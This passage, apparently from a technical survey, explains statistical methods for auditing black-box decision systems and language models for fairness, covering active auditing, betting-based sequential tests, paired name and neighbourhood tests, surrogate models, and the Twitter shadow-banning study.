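Eight attributes create 256 strata with about 31 queries each. The stratum of people in the majority on all eight attributes contains 43% of the population but gets only about 31 queries, so its error dominates the weighted result. Real attributes such as age and disability are often correlated, a case de Vos and colleagues leave for future work.

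Hospitals or employers may be unable to share queries that contain personal records. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), auditors share only the number of queries and the number of favourable decisions for each of the two groups. They have to add up these counts rather than average their separate gaps. If one auditor in the loan example held all the higher-income applications and another held the lower-income ones, each would measure a gap of zero, but their combined counts would give the correct gap of 12 points.

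Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors of a language model that classified online comments as toxic or not. The middle 90% of the auditors' estimates of the gap spanned 0.14 when they had similar collections of comments and 1.81, out of a possible 2, when their collections were very different. In the latter case, many auditors got the direction of the gap wrong.

Auditors who share only counts can easily lie. In one setting with a true gap of −0.23, two dishonest auditors alongside 20 honest ones could make the model appear fair by inventing counts. Biswas and colleagues' defence limits how much each auditor can contribute per round and gives less weight to auditors whose counts are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed. But the defence assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, and nearly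 fair models remained the hardest to judge correctly.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next query

In active auditing, the auditor uses earlier answers to choose the next query, whereas random sampling ignores what the auditor knows about the model. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose income reaches a certain threshold, and that the threshold is one of 1,024 possible amounts. Each application with an income in the middle of the remaining range eliminates half of the remaining amounts, so ten queries identify the threshold. If the auditor also knows the distribution of incomes in both groups, they can then calculate the gap in approval rates.

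The auditor can often stop even sooner. If the remaining thresholds imply gaps between 10 and 14 points, reporting 12 points guarantees an error of at most 2, whichever threshold is correct. Yan and Zhang apply this idea to any hypothesis class, the set of functions that the provider's model could be. Let V be the functions that agree with all the answers so far. The number of further queries needed in the worst case is

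Cost(V) = 0 if the largest and smallest gaps in V differ by at most 2ε,

Cost(V) = 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after answer y to query x) otherwise.

The auditor picks the query x whose less helpful answer leaves the fewest further queries to make. No deterministic method has a better worst case, but computing this number of queries, or even approximating it closely, is intractable for large classes. Yan and Zhang therefore offer a faster, randomised method. It proposes a candidate model and selects queries whose answers will either refute the candidate or, if they all match its predictions, determine the gap to within ε. If the candidate is refuted, a learning algorithm proposes a new one.

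The savings depend on how simple the model is. For linear classifiers with d features and normally distributed applicants, Yan and Zhang show that the number of queries grows roughly as the smaller of d and 1/ε². With 20 features and ε = 0.05, d is 20 and 1/ε² is 400, so active auditing helps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A small colour image has 150,528 features, far more than 400, so active auditing offers no such advantage there.

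Yan and Zhang prove a similar limit for richer classes. They measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. When this dimension is far above 1/ε², in some cases no method does much better than random sampling. Fixed, non-random strategies can do much worse, because two models may agree on every input such a strategy queries and differ on all the rest.

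Yan and Zhang also ran small experiments on COMPAS and on a dataset of student grades, with 20 to 120 queries. Their method left the narrowest range of possible gaps at every query budget, which limits how far a provider could change the gap after the audit without contradicting its audit answers. One or the other of the two active methods they tested generally had lower estimation error than random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other.

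Active auditing depends more on its assumptions than random sampling does. If the lender also refuses everyone under 21, and all the auditor's test applicants are 40, the search for an income threshold will finish normally and give an exact gap for a rule the lender doesn't use. A single wrong answer can do as much damage, because it may eliminate the true threshold. If 1% of answers are wrong at random, ten queries have a 9.6% chance of including at least one error. In a random sample, the same error rate would shrink a 12-point gap only to about 11.8 points.

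The auditor can check the result by sending some random applications and comparing the decisions with the inferred model's predictions. If all 300 of 300 match, the model is wrong for less than 1% of applicants, with 95% confidence. Yan and Zhang show that the resulting error in the gap is at most this rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. That limit is 2 percentage points for two equal groups but 20 points if the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, so small groups require many more test applications.

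### Bias probes for several groups

Ajarra and Basu (*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, 2026) extend active auditing to any number of groups and try to avoid reconstructing the whole model. The auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the provider returns only comparisons of the decisions. For two groups, the result is 1 if only the first applicant is approved, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both get the same decision. With random applicants, the average result equals the parity gap, regardless of how the auditor matches applicants from different groups. For more than two groups, they report the largest gap between any two.

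A bias probe is a function that predicts these comparisons. The algorithm ALeBi keeps every candidate probe that fits the answers so far and submits only sets of applicants on which those probes disagree. The number of queries it needs depends on two properties of the candidate probes. The Daniely–Shwartz dimension D measures how varied their predictions can be. The multi-star number s is the size of the largest collection of queries in which, for each query, some probe differs from a reference probe on that query alone. Ruling out each of those probes takes a separate query.

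Let ε now be the allowed probability that the learned probe predicts a comparison incorrectly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, any method needs at least max{D, min(s, 1/ε)} queries, and ALeBi needs at most min{s, D/ε}. With D = 10, s = 50 and ε = 0.01, both bounds equal 50, while learning without choosing the queries takes roughly D/ε = 1,000. The bounds can be far apart for other values.

Ajarra and Basu tested ALeBi on COMPAS, the student data, and German credit applications divided into four groups. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally much smaller than that of direct sampling or model reconstruction, although reconstruction was almost exact when it recovered the right model from the finite list of candidates. When ALeBi was compared with Yan and Zhang's method on COMPAS, the errors were 0.00002 and 0.00005, a difference too small to matter in a real audit. ALeBi's reports also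 show where disparities are largest. On COMPAS, disparities were larger for non-Caucasian defendants with several earlier arrests.

These results come from settings where the auditor has a suitable list of candidates and a pool of representative inputs. The provider must also offer the comparison service. Without it, the auditor can compute the comparisons from ordinary decisions, but 1,000 comparisons among four groups require 4,000 applications, and the provider reveals every individual decision.

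Ajarra and Basu also consider a provider that falsifies some answers to hide unfairness. Their robust version replaces each original query with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. In a COMPAS experiment with a 40% chance of falsification, its error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while the error of model reconstruction rose from zero to 0.074. However, if 100 queries would suffice with honest answers, the theoretical guarantee requires 415 repetitions of each at this rate of falsification, even if similar queries always have the same true answer.

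### Property testing

Theoretical computer scientists study a related problem called property testing, in which the tester decides from a few queries whether a function has a property or is far from having it. A tester with distance parameter ε must meet two conditions:

- If the function has the property, the tester accepts it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the function differs from every function with the property on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the tester rejects it with probability at least 2/3.

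The tester may give either answer for functions in between. Repeating the test and taking the majority verdict raises the probability of a correct answer from 2/3 to as close to 1 as the tester likes.

Consider a lender with 20 yes-or-no questions on its form that claims to use at most three of them. The auditor can test whether the decision depends on at most k = 3 variables as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of questions known to matter.
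2. Fill in a form at random, then make a second copy and redraw every answer that isn't on the list.
3. If the two decisions differ, some question outside the list matters. Change the first form into the second in stages, halving the set of suspects each time, until a single question is left. This takes at most five queries. Add the question to the list.
4. Reject the claim once the list contains four questions. Accept it if 49 pairs in a row produce no difference.

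A lender that uses three questions or fewer always passes, because the list of questions found to affect its decisions can never reach four. If the lender's rule differs from every three-question rule on at least 5% of forms, each random pair reveals a difference with probability at least 5%. The chance that 49 pairs in a row reveal no difference is at most about 8%. This can happen at no more than four stages, so the total risk of wrongly passing the lender is below 1/3. The test needs at most 412 queries, although there are more than a million possible forms.

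These guarantees carry over poorly to large learned models. A neural network usually responds at least slightly to almost every input, so a claim that it uses only three is false, though this may not matter in practice. The test above also draws all forms with equal probability. For an image classifier, drawing pixel values this way produces visual noise, and its behaviour on noise is weak evidence of its behaviour on photographs. Yan and Zhang note that efficient testers exist for specific classes such as decision trees and linear classifiers, but they knew of none for deciding which range a model's parity gap falls into.

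Measuring distance by the share of decisions that would have to change is also a poor fit for fairness. Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by 12 points. If the groups are equally large, approving another 12% of the disadvantaged group would remove the gap and change 6% of all decisions. If the disadvantaged group is only 5% of the population, the same correction would change 0.6% of decisions, so a tester with ε = 5% could accept the lender as fair despite the 12-point gap.

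### Stopping early without extra false alarms

The sample sizes so far apply when the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance. But auditors often want to look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear. With an ordinary significance test, each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who keeps checking the p-value will eventually reject even a system that obeys the rule.

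Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by treating the audit as a gambling game. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly draws one applicant from each group. Before seeing the two decisions, the auditor bets a fraction λ of the current wealth that only the group 1 applicant will be approved. After each pair,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for group 1 − decision for group 0)).

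With λ = 0.25, the first six pairs might go as follows:

| Pair | Group 1 | Group 0 | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 5 | Refused | Refused | 1 | 1.17 |
| 6 | Approved | Refused | 1.25 | 1.46 |

If the groups have equal approval rates, wins and losses are equally likely and the expected multiplier is 1, so the average wealth stays at 1 however long the game lasts. The chance of ever reaching 20 can't exceed 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality), because otherwise an auditor who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 1 on average. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every pair and report a difference as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

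Suppose that after about 200 pairs the auditor has 61 wins, 37 losses and a wealth of 19.4. Approval rates of 65% and 53% would produce roughly these counts. One more win raises the wealth to 24.3, and the audit stops.

The size of the bet affects how soon this happens. With λ = 0.5, the same 62 wins and 37 losses would have left the auditor with a wealth of only 0.6. Chugg and colleagues therefore adjust each bet automatically based on earlier results. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) uses betting to check whether customers of AI services receive the level of reasoning they bought. It instead averages the wealth over many betting fractions.

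In Chugg and colleagues' experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeated ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms. Correcting those tests for the number of looks made them slow, and the betting method almost always detected unfairness sooner at the same false-alarm rate. The provider can also change its model during the audit, because the 5% limit on false alarms holds as long as the approval rates are equal at every step. But the applicants must still represent the population, unless the auditor knows how to reweight them.

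A wealth of 24 is evidence that the approval rates differ, but it doesn't establish that the gap exceeds a legal limit such as 5 points. To test that, Chugg and colleagues subtract the limit from the difference in each bet and play two games, one for each direction, stopping when the wealth in either game reaches 40. The expected number of pairs grows roughly with 1/(gap − limit)². If the true gap is 12 points, testing against a 5-point limit takes about three times as many pairs as testing against a limit of zero, and testing against a 10-point limit takes about 36 times as many. The gap measured when the audit stops tends to be too large, because a chance run of large differences makes stopping more likely.

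Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show how hard these near-threshold cases can be. Their method repeatedly compares how well the answers fit a gap within the limit and a gap beyond it, and stops when one explanation is clearly better. They tested it on models that predict income from two US datasets, Adult and ACS, with a 5-point limit and 20 runs for each model. Besides demographic parity they measured equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people whose true outcome is favourable. The table gives the results for one type of model:

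| Dataset and measure | True gap | Sequential audit: mean queries | Correct verdicts | Fixed audit: queries | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 4,000 | 100% |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 4,000 | 100% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 4,000 | 95% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 3,362 | 100% |

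All the sequential failures in the table were inconclusive results, but for another model that complied with the limit, 2 of the 20 runs wrongly reported a violation. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim a formal limit on false alarms, so betting is the better choice for an auditor who needs one. Betting can be cautious, however. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used it to test for secretly substituted AI models, and the test raised an alarm in only 0.45% of honest cases, well below its nominal limit of 5%.

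Zhou and colleagues extend betting to auditors who use what they have already found to choose where to look next. They test the claim that the system performs acceptably in every subgroup above a certain size. The auditor can move from one suspicious subgroup to another, and rejects the claim if the wealth reaches 20. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Because the auditor seeks out difficult cases, the answers can't be used to estimate average performance. Finding no violation supports the claim only if the auditor's search would eventually find a bad subgroup wherever one existed.

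## Uncovering unknown behaviour with input comparisons and surrogate models

In an exploratory audit, the auditor has no stated rule to test and wants to find out which inputs affect the system's answers and how. The auditor can change an input and see whether the answer changes, or fit a surrogate model, a local model that imitates the system's answers, and study that instead. Both approaches can produce convincing but false patterns, so the auditor has to check any pattern with new queries.

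### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who is 24, earns €2,400 a month and owes €3,000. The auditor resubmits the form with only the age changed, to 44. If the lender approves the new form but would still refuse the original, age made the difference for this applicant.

One pair says little about other applicants. If the lender adds a few points for age to a score that depends mostly on income, changing the age alters the decision only for applicants near the cut-off. The auditor therefore repeats the comparison on many different forms. Let b be the number of pairs in which the lender approves only the first version, and c the number in which it approves only the second. The difference in approval rates over n pairs is

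(b − c)/n.

Pairs with the same decision on both versions don't affect the numerator. McNemar's test checks whether the difference could be due to chance by computing (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). If changes in both directions are equally likely, this value exceeds 3.84 at most about 5% of the time.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this design to 14 large language models told to act as hiring managers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. This is a gap of 510 pairs out of 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points (McNemar's statistic = 186). Later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black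 names, by up to 3.0 points.

The gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that changed. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.0-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out. An auditor who wants to know whether the name matters at all should report both figures. Some of the differences may also be random. Gao and colleagues used the setting that makes a model pick its most likely output, but even this doesn't guarantee the same answer every time.

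It can be hard to change only one feature of an input. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for salary estimates. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Average estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in every test. The researchers then varied the wording and the identity details separately on 300 résumés, using four models in two recruiter roles. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations. The male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Without the second experiment, the whole difference could easily have been attributed to the candidate's apparent gender.

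### Correlated inputs and proxies

Inputs in real applications tend to vary together, which makes it hard to tell from past decisions which of them the system uses. An input that is correlated with another can also act as a proxy for it. Suppose a lender never looks at ethnicity, but approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% from the south. If 80% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live in the north, the approval rates are

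white: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%,

Black: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%.

Approval rates differ by 15 points between ethnic groups, yet changing the ethnicity on a form never changes the decision. Changing only the district changes the approval rate by 30 points. The auditor needs both paired tests to see what the lender does, and data on where applicants live to work out how much this affects each group.

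Removing the sensitive field or the applicant's name doesn't necessarily remove the information it conveys. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity. *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of AI agents, warns that names used as proxies for race also suggest social class, so a difference in outcomes between two names may reflect either.

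Holding everything else fixed can also create applicants who don't exist. If the auditor changes a 50-year-old's age to 19 but keeps the 25 years of work experience, the auditor learns little about how the lender treats real 19-year-olds. The auditor can limit the test to plausible combinations, or change age and experience together and report their joint effect.

### A paired test of mortgage decisions

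Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested whether language models treat a neighbourhood as a proxy for race. They started with real US mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. For each application, they made a second version with the same applicant but the details of a majority-white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar relative income. This gave 8,373 pairs. Four small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, judged both versions under four prompts, making 267,936 decisions in total.

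Under the basic prompt, three of the four models refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the white-area ones. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood demographics reduced its average gap across states and groups from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points.

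Mistral-7B refused the minority-area and white-area versions of the applications at nearly the same rate, but it gave different reasons. Among the New York applications from Hispanic areas that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area ones. An applicant can do little with "other" as a reason. An auditor who recorded only the decisions would have missed this difference.

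The pairs differed in two fields, the area's relative income and its minority population share. The incomes were close but not always equal, so a small part of the gap could be due to income. A third version that changed only the minority share would have separated the two effects. The minority share is also a direct measure of the area's racial composition, which makes it a much more obvious signal than a postcode. Agarwal and colleagues add that the prompts contained no credit score, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete application.

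Other models and cues can give different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage. An auditor can't infer from this how the same models would respond to a change of neighbourhood.

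### Checking whether a system needs each input

Paired tests can also reveal inputs that a system collects but hardly uses. The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. According to *Access Denied* (2025), deployed models often have many inputs even though they would perform about as well with only a few of the strongest.

Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2021), in *Auditing Black-Box Prediction Models for Data Minimization Compliance*, test an input by giving it the same value for everyone. If A is the target algorithm, the instability for input j and constant value v is

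P(A(X) ≠ A(X with input j set to v)),

where X is a random applicant. Suppose that entering "single" for every applicant's marital status changes 0.4% of the lender's decisions. The lender could have replaced this question with a constant and decided 99.6% of cases in the same way. A system satisfies data minimisation at level β if every such replacement, for every input and every possible value, changes at least a fraction β of decisions. This lender therefore fails at the 1% level.

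A form with ten questions and ten possible answers to each has 100 replacements to test. Rastegarpanah and colleagues save queries by concentrating on the replacements most likely to fail. For each one, the auditor keeps a probability distribution for its instability. After S changed decisions and F unchanged ones, this is a Beta(S + ½, F + ½) distribution. To test the 1% level with 95% confidence, the auditor then proceeds as follows:

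1. For each replacement, calculate the probability that its instability is below 1%.
2. If these probabilities add up to 5% or less, the system passes.
3. If any one of them reaches 95%, the system fails.
4. Otherwise, test the replacement with the highest probability on another random applicant, update its distribution and return to step 1.

If the system ignores an input completely, about 190 unchanged decisions in a row are enough to reach 95%. In one experiment, the researchers added an unused question to a model that predicts income from census data. Their method detected the problem in all 20 runs, using about a tenth of the queries needed to test every replacement equally often. On three other models, it matched the result of an exhaustive audit with less than 5% of the queries.

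The test measures whether an input affects decisions, not whether the lender needs it. A lender that used star signs to reverse 5% of its decisions at random could pass at the 1% level, because replacing the star sign would change some decisions. The test also examines only one input at a time. Suppose a form asks for monthly and annual income, and the lender approves anyone for whom either figure is high enough. Replacing either figure alone with a low constant changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but the lender needs at least one of them.

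### Fitting a surrogate model

Testing inputs one by one becomes laborious when many of them interact. The general procedure for an exploratory audit, which Le Merrer and colleagues set out alongside their predicate audit, combines the answers in a surrogate model:

1. Choose some starting inputs and a query budget.
2. Craft a new input whose answer is likely to improve the surrogate.
3. Send it to the target algorithm and record the answer.
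4. Refit the surrogate to all the answers so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Analyse the surrogate, for example to see which inputs it relies on.
7. Use the surrogate to predict answers to new inputs, and check the predictions on the target algorithm.

Suppose the flight site promises only to rank by "relevance", and the auditor collects 200 result lists and records each flight's price, duration, stops and airline. A simple surrogate might give each flight a penalty and rank the lowest first:

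penalty = price + €12 per hour + €30 per stop − €25 if a partner airline operates the flight.

The last term suggests that the site favours its partners. There is a precedent in SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which regularly put competitors' flights on the second page of results. The surrogate also predicts that a partner's three-hour direct flight at €110 will be listed above a rival's €95 flight of the same length, because the partner's flight has a penalty of 110 + 36 − 25 = 121 and the rival's has a penalty of 131.

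The auditor can't invent flights, but can run new searches and look for pairs like this one. If the partner's flight usually comes first, this supports the surrogate. The site might still be favouring something else the partner's flights share, such as convenient departure times. To test this, the auditor can compare only flights that leave within half an hour of each other, or add departure time to the surrogate and refit it.

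This kind of audit takes more queries and more human judgement than checking a stated rule, and the provider can always dispute the surrogate. An accurate surrogate is also a working copy of the provider's model, so the provider may regard building one as theft.

### How well the surrogate matches the target

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the target algorithm:

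fidelity = P(S(X) = A(X)),

where S is the surrogate and X is a random input. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's answers with the truth. If the lender refuses many people who would repay, a faithful surrogate refuses them too. The auditor should measure fidelity on answers that played no part in fitting the surrogate, because a flexible model can reproduce its own training data almost perfectly and still predict new answers badly.

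Even then, high average fidelity can hide large errors for a small group. Suppose the lender refuses everyone under 21, but the surrogate hasn't learned this rule. A test on 1,000 new applications gives these (invented) results:

| Applicants | Number | Same decision | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or older | 970 | 951 | 98% |
| Under 21 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 963 | 96.3% |

The surrogate has high overall fidelity, but it is wrong for most applicants under 21, the group that the hidden rule affects. The auditor should therefore report fidelity for each group of interest and send extra test queries for the small groups. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to examine can start with the cases in which the surrogate and the target disagree. Here, 18 of the 37 disagreements involve applicants under 21, who make up 3% of the sample.

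A faithful surrogate can also rely on the wrong input. If nearly everyone in the south of the city is Black and nearly everyone in the north is white, a surrogate that uses ethnicity will match the decisions of a lender that uses district on almost every real application. More ordinary applications won't show which input the lender uses, so the auditor has to send ones that break the usual link between ethnicity and district, such as applications from white people in the south.

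### Explaining one decision with LIME

A surrogate for the whole system may have to be complicated, but a simple one may be enough near a single case. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) fits a surrogate around one input. It creates many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the target's output for each and fits a linear model that uses only a few of the input's features. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The linear model's weights then serve as an explanation of the decision.

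Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least €2,500 a month and owes at most €10,000. For an applicant who earns €2,400 and owes €3,000, small changes in income affect the decision but small changes in debt don't, so LIME would report that income matters. For another who earns €4,000 and owes €10,500, it would report that debt matters. Each explanation is right for its applicant, but neither describes the whole rule.

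The result also depends on how much LIME alters the copies. If it changes the first applicant's income by at most €50, the lender refuses every copy, so there is no difference in the answers to explain. If it makes very large changes, the linear model is fitted to applicants who are very unlike the original. An auditor can check an explanation by making the change it suggests, here raising the income to €2,500, and submitting the form. The auditor computes LIME explanations from the answers, whereas explanations supplied by the provider may be false.

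### Three early exploratory audits

XRay was a tool for finding which emails in a Gmail account triggered which advertisements. Its developers created several accounts, put different combinations of emails in them and recorded the advertisements that each account received. If an advertisement for running shoes appears mainly in accounts containing an email about a marathon, that email is the likely trigger. Varying the combinations separates emails that would otherwise always occur together. If each email has a 50% chance of going into each of ten accounts, the chance that two given emails end up in exactly the same accounts is 1 in 1,024. Advertisements don't appear on every visit, so XRay used a probabilistic model of the targeting rather than requiring a perfect match between the accounts containing an email and those showing an advertisement.

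Researchers auditing Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, had less control. They used several smartphones to record supply, demand, waiting times and prices at different places. They then fitted three linear regression models to predict how much Uber would multiply its fares in the next five minutes. They could test these predictions against the actual multipliers. But they couldn't set demand while holding supply fixed, so the regressions alone couldn't establish which of the two Uber's algorithm responded to.

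In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the records of defendants already scored by COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. It found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk and then not reoffend, according to the summary in *Tools for responsible decision-making in machine learning* (Rastegarpanah, 2021). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were fair because defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

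Both claims can be true. Consider two groups of 1,000 defendants with these (invented) results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk and reoffended | 300 | 180 |
| Labelled high-risk and did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk defendants who reoffended | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 40% | 17% |

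A high-risk label means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, which is Northpointe's standard. But people in group A who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label, which is what ProPublica objected to. If r is a group's reoffending rate, v the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders labelled high-risk, the definitions imply that

share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk = (r/(1 − r)) × ((1 − v)/v) × t.

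If v and t are the same for both groups but r differs, the share on the left must also differ, unless the tool makes no such errors. More data therefore couldn't have settled the dispute. The auditor has to say which kind of error matters and why. Recorded reoffending also depends on who the police arrest, so r may be a biased measure.

### Shadow banning on Twitter

A platform shadow-bans users when it makes them or their posts harder to find without telling them. In 2018 Twitter denied doing this and attributed some of the reported cases to bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested whether the bug explanation was plausible.

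The researchers used three tests that an outsider could run. They counted a user as banned if the user was missing from search suggestions, was missing from search results even for their exact username, or had posts that Twitter replaced with a notice that they were unavailable. A person could see and confirm each restriction the tests found, but Twitter might have restricted users in other ways that the tests couldn't detect.

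In April 2020 they tested more than 2.5 million profiles. They started with four kinds of account: random users, celebrities, suspected bots and members of the French parliament. From each account, they followed recent replies and retweets to collect a neighbourhood of up to 1,123 users. The share of banned users was 2.34% in the neighbourhoods of random users, 1.97% for suspected bots, 0.74% for celebrities and 0.50% for members of parliament. The random accounts all dated from before late 2015, because Twitter had since made its range of account numbers too large to sample.

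The researchers first looked for profile features that could predict a ban. Over 97% of profiles weren't banned, so a model that always predicted "not banned" would have been right over 97% of the time without showing which features mattered. They therefore used a sample of 9,626 profiles, half of them banned. Their best model was right for 80.6% of the profiles held back for testing. It used 18 features, including the numbers of posts and media files, and no single feature was decisive.

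This accuracy would be much less impressive on ordinary users. If the model were right 80.6% of the time for both banned and unbanned users, and 2.34% of users were banned, only about 9% of the users it flagged would be banned. The model is evidence that the features contain information about bans, but it can't reliably identify banned users.

#### Testing the bug hypothesis

To make the claim "it was a bug" testable, the researchers assumed that every user has the same probability of being banned, independently of everyone else. They set this probability to the observed rate of 2.34%. The number of banned users in a neighbourhood of n people then follows a binomial distribution with an average of 0.0234n. For a neighbourhood of 703 people, the average is 16.5 and the standard deviation is 4, so a count of 25 would be unusual.

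In one neighbourhood of that size, 45.4% of users were banned. The table shows the five neighbourhoods that were least likely under the hypothesis:

| Users | Expected bans | Observed bans (approx.) | Probability under the bug hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 703 | 16 | 319 | 10⁻³¹⁵ |
| 605 | 14 | 268 | 10⁻²⁶¹ |
| 937 | 22 | 310 | 10⁻²⁵⁵ |
| 796 | 19 | 192 | 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| 763 | 18 | 173 | 10⁻¹¹² |

Picking out the most extreme of the 947 neighbourhoods around random users exaggerates the evidence, but multiplying each probability by 947 to correct for this makes no practical difference. Bans were clearly clustered, and other large neighbourhoods had far fewer bans than expected.

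#### The contagion model

The researchers then tried a model in which bans spread between people who interact. Each user starts out banned with probability p₀, and each initially banned user passes the ban to each neighbour with probability β. If β = 0, bans don't spread and the model is the same as the bug hypothesis.

Many combinations of p₀ and β produce an overall ban rate of 2.34%. The researchers chose the pair that best matched a second measurement, the 9.3% chance that a neighbour of a banned user was also banned, which is about four times the overall rate. This gave p₀ = 1.5% and β = 9.55%. They simulated this model 10,000 times on each neighbourhood and compared the results with the real counts. The real counts were likely under this model 2.68 times as often as under the bug hypothesis, and very unlikely under the bug hypothesis 5.35 times as often as under this model.

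The contagion model fits the data much better than the bug hypothesis, but that isn't strong evidence that bans spread from user to user. The model includes the bug hypothesis as a special case and has an extra parameter, which the researchers chose to match the clustering. Any reasonable model that allows clusters would fit the data better than one that rules them out.

Other explanations would produce clusters too. Twitter might have restricted users who posted about certain topics, and people who share interests tend to interact. It might have targeted groups of automated accounts that retweeted each other. A bug could also cause clusters if it affected only one language or one version of the app. The only kind of bug the study rejects is one that bans all users independently and with equal probability. In *Algorithmic audits of AIs* (2024), Le Merrer likewise notes that the contagion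 model is far more likely than the bug hypothesis but not necessarily right.

The data also come from a single moment. Nearly all users whose posts were hidden were also missing from search suggestions, but only 9% of those missing from suggestions had hidden posts. This would fit a system of increasingly severe penalties, but the researchers would have had to follow the same users over time to see whether one restriction led to the next.

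### Guarding against patterns that arise by chance

An auditor who examines many inputs, groups and models runs the same risk of false alarms as one who tests many rules. The risk grows if the auditor uses the same answers to find a pattern and to test it. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) points out that most classical statistical methods assume that the analyst's question doesn't depend on the data, so they become unreliable when analysts keep choosing new questions based on earlier results.

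The simplest protection is to set aside some queries before looking at any answers. With a budget of 1,000, the auditor might use 700 to explore and keep 300 for testing. Any single pattern that arose by chance then has a 5% probability of passing a test at the 5% significance level on the held-out answers. Each held-out set can be used this way only once. If the auditor adjusts the surrogate after a disappointing result and tests it on the same 300 answers again, those answers are no longer independent evidence.

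An auditor who runs many tests also has to apply a stricter standard to each. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which limits the risk of even one false finding. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial gaps, so the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.0036. Two gaps were no longer significant, those of Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041). In *AgentFairBench*, only four of 34 results were significant after correction.

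Agarwal and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/m, and keeps the first k. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, with the rest above 0.1. Bonferroni keeps two findings and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an auditor looking for leads, because checking a false lead takes only some extra queries. The auditor may prefer Bonferroni before accusing a provider in public.

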